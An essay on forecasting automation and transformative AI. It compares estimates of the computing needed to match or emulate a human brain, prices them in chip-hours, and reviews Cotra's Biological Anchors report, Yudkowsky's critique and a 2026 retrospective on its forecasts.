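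### Why exponentially cheaper computing can bring steady automation

Scholl and Hanson found no surge in automation during twenty years in which computing got far cheaper. Hanson had already proposed an explanation in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015), a review of a book by Martin Ford. He noted that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while machines displaced workers at a fairly steady rate, and inferred that jobs differ greatly in the computing power needed to automate them.

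If one job needs ten times as much computing power as another, and the next needs ten times as much again, each tenfold fall in price makes only one more job affordable. *Lognormal Jobs*, on Overcoming Bias, gives a version with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the required power follows a bell curve. If the median job needs M units of computing power, firms can afford C units, and one standard deviation is s powers of ten, the share of jobs that machines can do is

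Φ((log₁₀ C − log₁₀ M) / s),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point.

Suppose firms can at first afford one ten-thousandth of the computing that the median job needs, and computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. The table compares a wide spread of difficulty across jobs (s = 4) with a narrow one (s = 1).

| Year | Price of computing | Jobs automated, wide spread | Jobs automated, narrow spread |
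|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1/100 | 31% | 2% |
| 20 | 1/10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 1/1,000,000 | 69% | 98% |
| 40 | 1/100,000,000 | 84% | 99.997% |

With the wide spread, machines take over 15 to 19% of jobs each decade. With the narrow one, they take over almost no jobs for ten years, and then nearly all of them within twenty. The price falls identically in both cases, so a steady past rate of automation is evidence about how jobs are spread as well as how fast machines improve.

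The lognormal curve is approximately straight, and only in the middle. In the wide case, the share automated would have been about 2% twenty years before the table begins and 7% ten years before, so the gain per decade rises from 4 percentage points to 9, then 15, then 19. Econlib (2011) raised this objection to Hanson, arguing that the bottom of a long S-curve can look like a straight line until the curvature starts to matter. Hanson assumes an even spread over many orders of magnitude in a passage quoted in Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way*. Such a spread would give a constant rate, but nobody has measured the distribution directly.

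The rate also depends on how quickly the relevant price falls. If it fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimated for AI test scores, the forty years in the table would shrink to about seven, though automation could still be steady. Hanson's review also used AI researchers' informal estimates of past progress to suggest that broadly human-level AI was more than two to four centuries away. Progress since then has been much faster than those estimates implied, so the old pace is a poor guide even if jobs are widely spread.

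If many jobs were similarly hard to automate, automation would come in bursts and lulls, as Hanson acknowledges. A reader of *Lognormal Jobs* suggested that jobs might bunch at the difficult end if harder work tends to be more valuable. Hanson replied that real jobs vary widely in what they require, and he saw no reason for many of them to sit at the limit of human ability. There is some evidence from language models that many kinds of desk work could become automatable at about the same time. In the data that Sartor and colleagues used, workers accepted between 50% and 69% of the models' answers in every job family, excluding tasks unsuited to language models. The evidence is weak, because averages for whole families can hide large differences between tasks.

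The argument also ranks every job on a single scale, by the computing power needed to automate it, which assumes much of what a case for technology neutrality would need to show. Drafting contracts may be low on the scale for a language model but far out of reach for a welding robot. A new technology can change the order of jobs on the scale, so a job that seemed decades away from automation may become cheap to automate even if the price of computing doesn't fall. A single scale makes more sense for a machine that could do everything a person can, such as the emulated workers Hanson has also written about, because computing power would then be the main limit on which jobs it could do.

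## The hourly cost of matching a brain

Forecasters use the human brain to estimate how much computing a machine would need to do everything a person can. Some estimate the computing needed to perform tasks as well as a brain by any method, and others estimate the computing needed to emulate a brain.

At 2026 chip prices, the central estimates are about $2 an hour for hardware that matches the brain's performance and $40,000 an hour for a brain emulation. Both machines would have the same abilities and could run on the same chips, so an hour of either should cost about the same if the cost of automation didn't depend on the underlying technology.

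### From the retina to $3 an hour

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it does a job that computers could already do. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs used about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

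Moravec's estimate assumes that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina, and that programs for language or planning could be as efficient as programs for detecting edges. Nobody had written programs that matched people at language or planning, so he had no way to check.

Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, put a price on Moravec's figure for the research group AI Impacts. Grace converted instructions to arithmetic operations with an empirical formula,

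MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89,

where MFLOPS is millions of FLOP/s. For 100 million MIPS, it gives about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had estimated that each FLOP/s of computing power cost about 10^−13 dollars an hour, so the hardware for a brain would cost about $3 an hour.

Grace pointed out that if these inputs were right, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would already have happened. No machine in 2015 could do a person's job for $3 an hour, so at least one of the assumptions was wrong.

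The price also depends on which aspect of computing one measures. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* compares brains and computers by how fast they move information around a network, using a supercomputer test that counts traversed edges per second. By this measure, the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as the best supercomputer of the time, and matching it would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. That is at least 1,500 times Grace's figure, which also came from AI Impacts.

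### Carlsmith's four methods

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four methods of estimating that power. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the brain's signals. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to one another across junctions called synapses. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average. If it takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model what one spike does at a synapse, modeling the whole brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's best guess is 10^15, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

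The functional method, which Moravec used, is to find a part of the brain that software can already imitate, then scale up. The two common starting points are the retina and the visual cortex. Carlsmith trusts this method less because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does. Some newer neural-network models of retinal cells also suggest figures above the mechanistic range.

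The limit method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each FLOP corresponds to at least one erased bit, the brain does the equivalent of at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive but finds it persuasive enough to put the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

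The communication method uses the brain's internal bandwidth, as AI Impacts did. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and did not vet the estimates.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. None of the methods finds the minimum, since a machine might do the same tasks more efficiently than the brain does. In 2020, a chip with about 10^14 FLOP/s cost roughly $10,000, so 10^15 FLOP/s cost about $100,000. Spread over three years of continuous use, that is about $4 an hour. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would cost from 4 cents to $380 an hour, and some professionals charge as much as the top of that range.

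### How much detail an emulation needs

An emulation has to do more than match the brain's performance. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model that produces the brain's outputs by reproducing the brain's internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the person's style but would probably invent an answer when asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation would either have the memory or lack it, as the person would.

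The cost depends on how detailed the brain emulation is. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a series of levels of detail and estimated that running a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 FLOP/s. Participants in their workshop considered three levels the most plausible, and Grace calculated what each would have cost in 2015. The table adds Moravec's figure and one from Kurzweil for comparison.

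| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, scaled up from the retina | 3 × 10^13 | $3 |
| Kurzweil, functional imitation of the brain | 10^16 | $1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, network of spiking neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10^22 | $1 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry within each neuron | 10^25 | $1 trillion |

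Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when $1 million would buy enough hardware. For the network of spiking neurons, they got 2019 by extending the price trend for supercomputers and 2042 by extending the trend for ordinary computers. The 2019 forecast was far too early. According to Carlsmith, the Fugaku supercomputer offered 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020 and cost about $1 billion, including development. At that price, the required 10^18 FLOP/s would have cost $2.5 billion.

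Zanichelli and colleagues say that hardware requirements remain "radically uncertain" because nobody knows which biological details matter. They analyse two models as reference points. The simpler one treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments, calculates the currents through each, and lets synapses strengthen or weaken for a few seconds after use.

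Even the detailed model has no long-term learning, so it could not form new memories, and it omits the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons. A faithful emulation might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

### From operations to chips

djbinder (2026), in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worked out how many chips the five-compartment model would need. The unit is Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that rents for about $2 an hour. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed arithmetic, so the steps need checking.

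A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. The model updates all of them 10,000 times per second of simulated time. Each neuron takes 3.45 million FLOP/s and each synapse 80,000, which gives

(8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6) + (1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4) ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Synapses account for 98% of the total. An H100 performs 67 trillion ordinary FLOP/s, so the arithmetic alone would require about 209,000 chips. The chips would also have to read the state of every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second, and waiting for that data would raise the number of chips to between 400,000 and a million. Adding long-term learning roughly doubles the arithmetic, to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

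Most of this computation is unnecessary because a typical cortical neuron fires only one to five times a second, so at nearly every update no spike has reached the synapse. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and calculates in one step how the synapse has changed since the last spike. Each update takes about 100 FLOP. At one spike per second, a synapse needs about 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, a reduction of 800 times.

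The computation for the whole simulation falls by much less, because the equations for the neurons still have to run at every time step. Before long-term learning is added, the total falls only about 44-fold, from 1.4 × 10^19 to 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Processing spikes also requires access to scattered places in memory, which graphics chips handle badly, and many spikes have to travel between chips. djbinder therefore assumes a 10- to 50-fold reduction and considers the lower end easier to defend.

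With a 25-fold saving, the model with long-term learning needs about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Storing numbers at half the usual precision doubles the chip's speed, so roughly 9,000 chips could do the arithmetic. djbinder gets about 5,000, apparently by counting the gain from lower precision twice. The error does not affect the final estimate, because memory now determines how many chips are needed. A synapse needs memory whether or not it is active, and storing them all takes about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so this requires about 40,000 chips.

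| Case | Memory needed | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synapses removed | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Moderate removal of weak synapses | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Aggressive removal of weak synapses | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The central figure of $40,000 an hour therefore relies on deleting many of the brain's weakest synapses, and no one has shown that a detailed simulation would still work without them. Keeping them raises the estimate to $80,000 an hour.

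Two other sources give similar numbers. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that a human-scale simulation would take about 20,000 chips, assuming the simplest kind of neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the El Capitan supercomputer has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is enough on paper for djbinder's emulation. They also report that such machines typically cost $600 million, which comes to about $13,700 an hour over five years of continuous use, before electricity and staff.

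Actual simulations have been much less efficient. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, and the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. At that speed, each simulated hour would take at least 900,000 chip-hours, about 45 times djbinder's central figure. The chips were older and had only 16 gigabytes of memory each, which explains part of the gap. But the simulation was easier than the one djbinder priced, with 48 trillion synapses instead of 170 trillion and connections guessed from brain scans. According to Schons, the chips spent much of their time waiting for data from one another.

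More biological detail could raise the cost a lot. If each neuron needed 500 compartments instead of five, and the computation rose in proportion, the neurons alone would take 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Event-driven simulation would not reduce that, so the emulation would need about 230,000 chips and cost $460,000 an hour. In the central case, chips with more memory would reduce the number needed. Zanichelli and colleagues mention one with 288 gigabytes, and about 7,000 of those could hold two petabytes, though each would presumably cost more to rent.

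### The cost of the scan

These figures are all running costs. An emulation also has the fixed cost of mapping the brain's connections. To make this map, called a connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain, slice it thinly, photograph the slices at a resolution of about 10 to 20 nanometres, and trace every neuron through the images.

The largest piece of human brain imaged in this way is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. djbinder estimates the cost at roughly $100 billion with electron microscopes, or $4 billion with expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue with a gel until the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. The lower estimate depends on combining fast optics with fine resolution in a way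 that no one has yet demonstrated.

Schons extrapolates from mouse brains to estimate that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. These estimates assume that software will take over proofreading, the most laborious step so far, in which people check traced neurons by hand. In one human sample, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that speed, proofreading a whole brain would take 300 billion hours.

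The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. It fell by about 12% a year, much more slowly than the price of computing. Mapping a human connectome for $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. Progress may be speeding up, since a new AI system for tracing neurons reportedly made proofreading 84 times as fast on good images.

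To turn a map of connections into a working model, researchers would have to learn how each type of neuron responds to its inputs and how its synapses change over hours and days. djbinder estimates that a million laboratory measurements of these changes would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed. Most of this would be a one-time expense for the whole field, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules their neurons follow.

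Running many copies of an emulation would spread the fixed cost of the scan. If a scan cost $4 billion and a single emulation ran continuously for ten years, the scan would add about $46,000 to the cost of each hour, slightly more than the central estimate of the running cost. With 100 copies, it would add about $460 an hour for each copy. A $100 billion scan would add $1.1 million an hour for one copy, or $11,000 an hour for each of 100 copies.

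### One chip or twenty thousand

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. Carlsmith's central figure therefore requires about one chip, which costs $2 an hour, while djbinder's emulation requires 20,000 chips, which cost $40,000 an hour. The estimates differ for three reasons.

- The emulation performs about 1,200 times as many operations, because it has to reproduce how the brain works as well as what it does.
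- It uses a slower kind of arithmetic. The H100 reaches 10^15 FLOP/s only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers. Spikes arrive irregularly, so an emulation would run at about an eighth of that speed.
- It needs about 2.2 times as many chips to store its synapses as it needs for the arithmetic.

Multiplied together, these factors give about 20,000.

The one-chip figure depends partly on what Carlsmith chose to measure. The estimate assumes memory and communication are always sufficient, and Carlsmith warns against using it to decide which actual computers could match a brain. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 170 trillion synapses would fill the memory of more than 2,100 H100s, which together cost about $4,250 an hour. To match a brain, a single chip would therefore have to store human-level knowledge and skill far more compactly than the brain appears to.

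That may be possible, and sharing can also reduce the cost of memory. Many users can share one stored copy of a language model, because using the model does not change it. But emulations that learn would each need their own set of synapses.

The larger omission is software. If Carlsmith is right, a firm can rent enough computing power to match a brain for $2 an hour, but it also needs a program that does useful work with it. Carlsmith says such a program may be very hard to create and does not estimate what it would cost. One image-recognition network took about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. For this reason, a colleague used Carlsmith's figures as an input to estimates of training costs.

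In the break-even rule, the $2 is one part of the running cost, c, of a system whose fixed cost, F, is unknown. Emulation has a much higher c, but its F is easier to describe because the scan and the rules for neurons would supply the software. Supporters favor emulation because engineers could copy a working mind without knowing how to design one. Comparing $2 with $40,000 therefore exaggerates the advantage of matching the brain by other means, at least until someone has paid for the software those means require.

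The two routes have also gained unequally from cheaper hardware. Grace expected the price of computing to fall tenfold every four years, which would have made computing about 560 times cheaper by 2026. An H100 rented at $2 an hour does ordinary arithmetic only about three times more cheaply than Grace's 2015 figure, and dense, low-precision arithmetic about 50 times more cheaply. Rental prices include electricity and profit, which Grace's figure probably leaves out, so the true falls are somewhat larger. Chip designers built the faster circuits mainly for neural networks, so part of emulation's disadvantage may be path-dependent. The same could be true of scanning, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

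The estimates could still converge. Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest figure for an emulation, 10^15 FLOP/s, equals Carlsmith's best guess for matching the brain's performance. If most biological detail turns out not to matter, engineers could leave it out, making an emulation much cheaper.

### Hanson's case for emulated workers

Hanson has argued that emulations, once they exist, would keep many jobs for a long time, even in competition with other software. Human workers lose tasks to machines partly because computing gets cheaper while wages do not. An emulation also runs on computers, so its cost would fall along with the cost of other software.

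Suppose ordinary software needs a chip-hours to do a task, an emulation needs b, and a chip-hour costs p. The cost of the software relative to the emulation is

(a × p) / (b × p) = a / b.

Software's cost relative to a person paid w is a × p / w, which falls whenever chips get cheaper. When software is compared with an emulation, the price of chips cancels out because both run on chips. Software can therefore take over a task from an emulation only if programs improve, and Hanson expected them to improve slowly outside the areas where they were already strong.

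The 2026 estimate reverses this argument. djbinder expects an emulation to run at one to five times human speed, so an hour of human work would take 4,000 to 20,000 chip-hours. By the same estimate, one running copy of a frontier AI model uses 8 to 16 chips. Even with 16 chips, the model could take 250 times as long as a person on a task and cost no more than the emulation. Cheaper chips would not close this gap, for the same reason that Hanson thought they would not put emulations at a disadvantage.

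AI models have also improved much faster than Hanson expected. Carlsmith's examples of human-level tasks include solving a complex software problem within an hour and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. AI models can now do both kinds of work without simulating a brain, on hardware much closer to Carlsmith's one chip than to djbinder's 20,000. The cost of using agents in practice is a separate question.

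AI still does many tasks badly, such as most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and an emulation of a skilled person could presumably do them, but so could the person. At djbinder's central estimate, an hour of an emulation's work costs between $8,000 and $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the $200 an hour that a senior professional might cost. If chip prices fell by 35% a year, the long-run rate for computing in Roodman and Bye's comparison, an emulation's hourly cost would take about 9 to 12 years to fall to $200. It could take longer, because the number of chips an emulation needs now depends on memory capacity, which has grown much more slowly than processing speed.

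Brain emulation would also start late. Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years. Hanson's argument works best if emulations arrive while other software is still weak, but on current trends AI will have had decades to take over the remaining tasks by then. A long halt to AI development or a sharp rise in funding for emulation could change the order.

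Engineers might also make emulations cheaper by training a smaller neural network to imitate one. djbinder thinks this could work for a few seconds of behaviour but is much less confident that it could capture how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years. The smaller network would not reproduce the brain's internal causes, so by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition it would be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary. Its cost would depend on the same things as any other neural network's.

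## The Biological Anchors estimates of training cost

Carlsmith's figure covers the cost of hardware for a human-level program, but not the cost of creating the program. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train such a program, assuming that developers used neural networks and the methods of 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, which the report defines as AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. That is a much higher standard than doing one stated job as well as a competent person.

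Nobody knew how much training such a system would need, so Cotra considered six hypotheses and gave each a probability. Each starts from a quantity in biology, its "anchor". One compares training with a child's learning, and another with the whole of evolution. The other four apply what was known about training neural networks to a model whose size is based on the brain or the genome.

### What each anchor multiplies

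The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, it performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because neural networks learn much more slowly than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text and still could not do most language-based jobs.

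The evolution anchor is the computation done by all the nervous systems that have existed since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, around 10,000 FLOP/s. That makes 10^25 FLOP/s in total, or 10^41 FLOP over about 10^16 seconds.

The remaining anchors use a formula for training neural networks,

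training FLOP = S × L × D,

where S is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, L is the "effective horizon length" in subjective seconds, and D is the number of training examples. A subjective second is the amount of work a person does in a second, such as reading three or four words.

Cotra set S at 10^16, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, on the assumption that engineers' designs would be somewhat less efficient. Existing networks have a fairly stable ratio of operations to parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. From that ratio she estimated that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The number of examples grows with the number of parameters P, roughly as

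D = 1,700 × P^0.8.

The horizon length L is how long a model must act before its developers can tell whether a change has improved it. L is about a second for predicting the next word and could be years for learning a new profession. It describes training, whereas the time horizon describes the finished system. Cotra called L her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short, medium and long ranges, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year.

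For the medium horizon, the central values give 10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra combined probability distributions instead of single values, and her median is lower, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

The case for long horizons rests on people's ability to learn new skills quickly. Cotra thought a transformative model would need this ability, and that evolution had produced it by selecting among animals that lived for months or years. If training has to work the same way, each example could take a year of simulated experience. But developers might avoid such long examples by having people reward good behaviour at each step, or by breaking long problems into short ones. Several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training cost, which would make the horizon very short.

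The genome anchor keeps the long horizon, about five years on average, but assumes far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and evolution found the human brain by searching among genomes rather than among brains. If developers could do the same, 750 million parameters would be enough. Cotra tested the idea on a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She estimated that this would cost $200 million with an ordinary network of three billion parameters, which would explain why nobody had managed it, but less than $3 million by the genome method. Researchers had tried and failed to build fast learners of this kind, which she took as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

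| Anchor | What it is based on | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation over 32 years, times 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 32 seconds per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Genome-sized set of parameters, 5 years per example | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 8.8 hours per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
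| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 year per example | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that even 10^41 FLOP would not be enough. The lifetime median is ten times the product given above because Cotra ruled out amounts of computing that developers had already used and gave less probability to those they could easily have afforded. No company had trained a transformative model, although one could have done so for about $10 million if 10^24 FLOP were enough.

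Secondary accounts often give different figures. Course material from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, swaps the probabilities for short and long horizons, and a 2026 article discussed below puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP.

### The anchors in dollars

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, which she considered optimistic. At that price, the lifetime anchor comes to $100 billion, about the cost of a large government programme. The medium-horizon anchor comes to $300 quadrillion, roughly 3,500 times the world's annual economic output, and the evolution anchor to about three million times that amount.

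These are all fixed costs. A model that performs 10^16 operations per subjective second would cost about $360 an hour to run at human speed under the genome anchor and all three horizon lengths. A firm could therefore know such a model's running cost exactly and still be uncertain about its training cost by a factor of ten million.

The six anchors are competing guesses about the least computing that training would require, so the wide spread between them does not show that cost depends heavily on the technology. If two of the methods worked, developers would use the cheaper one. Cotra's probabilities describe uncertainty about one route, scaled-up neural networks, more than differences between routes. Brain emulation and hand-written software have no anchors of their own.

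### How the estimates became a date

To get a date, Cotra forecast how much computing developers could afford each year and how quickly better methods would reduce the amount they needed. Her best guess was that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that the price of computing would then halve every 2.5 years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending on it to double about every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Better methods would halve the computing needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit.

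Under these assumptions, the price of computing would have halved ten times between 2025 and 2050, so a dollar would buy about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. An economy that produced $21 trillion in 2020 and grew 3% a year would produce about $51 trillion in 2050, so a developer could spend about $510 billion, enough for about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Better methods would have cut the medium-horizon requirement by a factor of 1,000, the maximum assumed for it, to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. A developer could therefore afford the computing required by that anchor and the three cheaper ones. The long-horizon anchor would still require at least 10^34 FLOP, and the evolution anchor at least 10^36.

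The four affordable anchors have a combined probability of 65%, but each is a wide distribution that lies partly above what a developer could pay. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, puts the model's overall probability for 2050 at about 46%. *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander's review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the model's results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

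### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that estimates of this kind cannot work. The essay is an imagined dialogue that begins with Moravec, who forecast in 1988 that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second, his estimate for the brain at the time, by about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive with them. The supercomputers came in 2008, but human-level AI did not come with them.

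Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but the second is much harder to measure, and they know almost nothing about the third. An estimate in FLOP therefore has no meaning until someone specifies what the builders know.

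Yudkowsky argued that the missing number can't be derived from the brain, because the brain computes so differently from a chip. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can't do many steps one after another and makes up for this by doing a vast number at once. A chip can do a billion steps in a row. It can also imitate parallel operations by doing them in turn, but a slow parallel machine can't in general imitate a fast serial one. Some tasks that take a brain an enormous number of operations may therefore take a chip only a few. Chips also calculate exactly, while neurons are noisy, and the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics requires for its computation. Yudkowsky was confident that designers who knew what they were doing could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses, but how many fewer depends on knowledge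 that nobody has yet.

If this is right, the anchors are too high by an unknown amount. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy accepted most of the specific criticisms but defended the report in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that if scaled-up versions of existing methods would eventually work, their cost is an upper limit, and a cleverer method could only bring transformative AI sooner.

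It is fair to use the anchors as upper limits, but an upper limit gives little information about the actual cost. In 2020, the evolution anchor's limit was 10^24 dollars, and even the medium-horizon limit was more than the world could pay. Yudkowsky responded that an estimate everyone expects to be too high should not have 2050 as its midpoint.

His imagined Open Philanthropy spokesperson also replies that the method was at least stable, since it would have given an estimate of about 2050 if someone had used it in earlier years. However, according to Hadshar, Cotra had moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 by August 2022.

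### The 2026 retrospective

Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. By then, most forecasts of human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He judged that Cotra had been right about nearly everything except the conclusion. AI had improved by using more computing, much as she expected, but she had the growth rates wrong.

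He relied on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who had checked a successor to Cotra's model against data from Epoch AI. The successor, published by Tom Davidson in 2023, added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while the actual figure was 10.7-fold. The two forecasts were close on spending and chip prices. But algorithms became about 3 times as efficient each year, compared with an expected 1.3 times, and developers also lengthened their training runs, which neither model allowed for. In logarithmic terms, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap. (Crox's own write-up gives a wider gap, about 12-fold against 2.5-fold.)

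Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Even a 16-month halving time would have been too slow, since it means efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year.

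Such an error compounds. After six years, growth of 3.6-fold a year multiplies effective compute by about 2,200, while growth of 10.7-fold a year multiplies it by 1.5 million. The table starts from GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and shows when effective compute would reach each anchor's median at a constant growth rate.

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
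| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates are later than those in the middle column because her model limits spending and algorithmic progress. Real growth would also slow eventually, so the later dates in the last column are probably too early.

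### A dispute over test-time computation

Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, but Alexander thought this had not happened. He acknowledged one break in the trend around 2024, when developers began to let models compute for longer before answering (test-time computation), but he considered it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

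A rebuttal on LessWrong cites estimates that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, only 2.5 times as much as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Since GPT-5 was still much better than GPT-4, the rebuttal argues that something other than training compute must have improved it, namely test-time computation. On this view, the change in how AI scales is just what Yudkowsky had predicted. A commenter replied that test-time computation gives only a limited boost, because running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

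Test-time computation probably doesn't explain why the forecast date was wrong, since faster algorithmic progress is enough to explain the error. But it matters a good deal for cost, because it moves spending from the fixed cost, F, to the running cost, c, in the break-even rule. A company can train a smaller model and pay more each time someone uses it. Cotra's report estimates only the computation needed for training, which could differ greatly between two systems with the same ability. Neither side of the dispute measured how much of the recent improvement came from test-time computation and how much from algorithmic progress.

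### Whether the anchors were right

Astral Codex Ten argues that correcting the growth rates for computing and algorithms turns the old model into a good forecast, and that Crox got a date of 2030 by putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version. Crox's calculation does not quite support this, because the new growth rates alone moved the date of full automation only from 2040 to late 2034.

The rest of the change came from a lower compute requirement. Crox estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Combining this estimate with Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% would take a million times as much effective compute cut the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. On its own, the lower requirement moved the date to 2032, a larger shift than the growth rates produced. With both changes, the model gave late 2028, and Crox's average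 over several scenarios was 2030.

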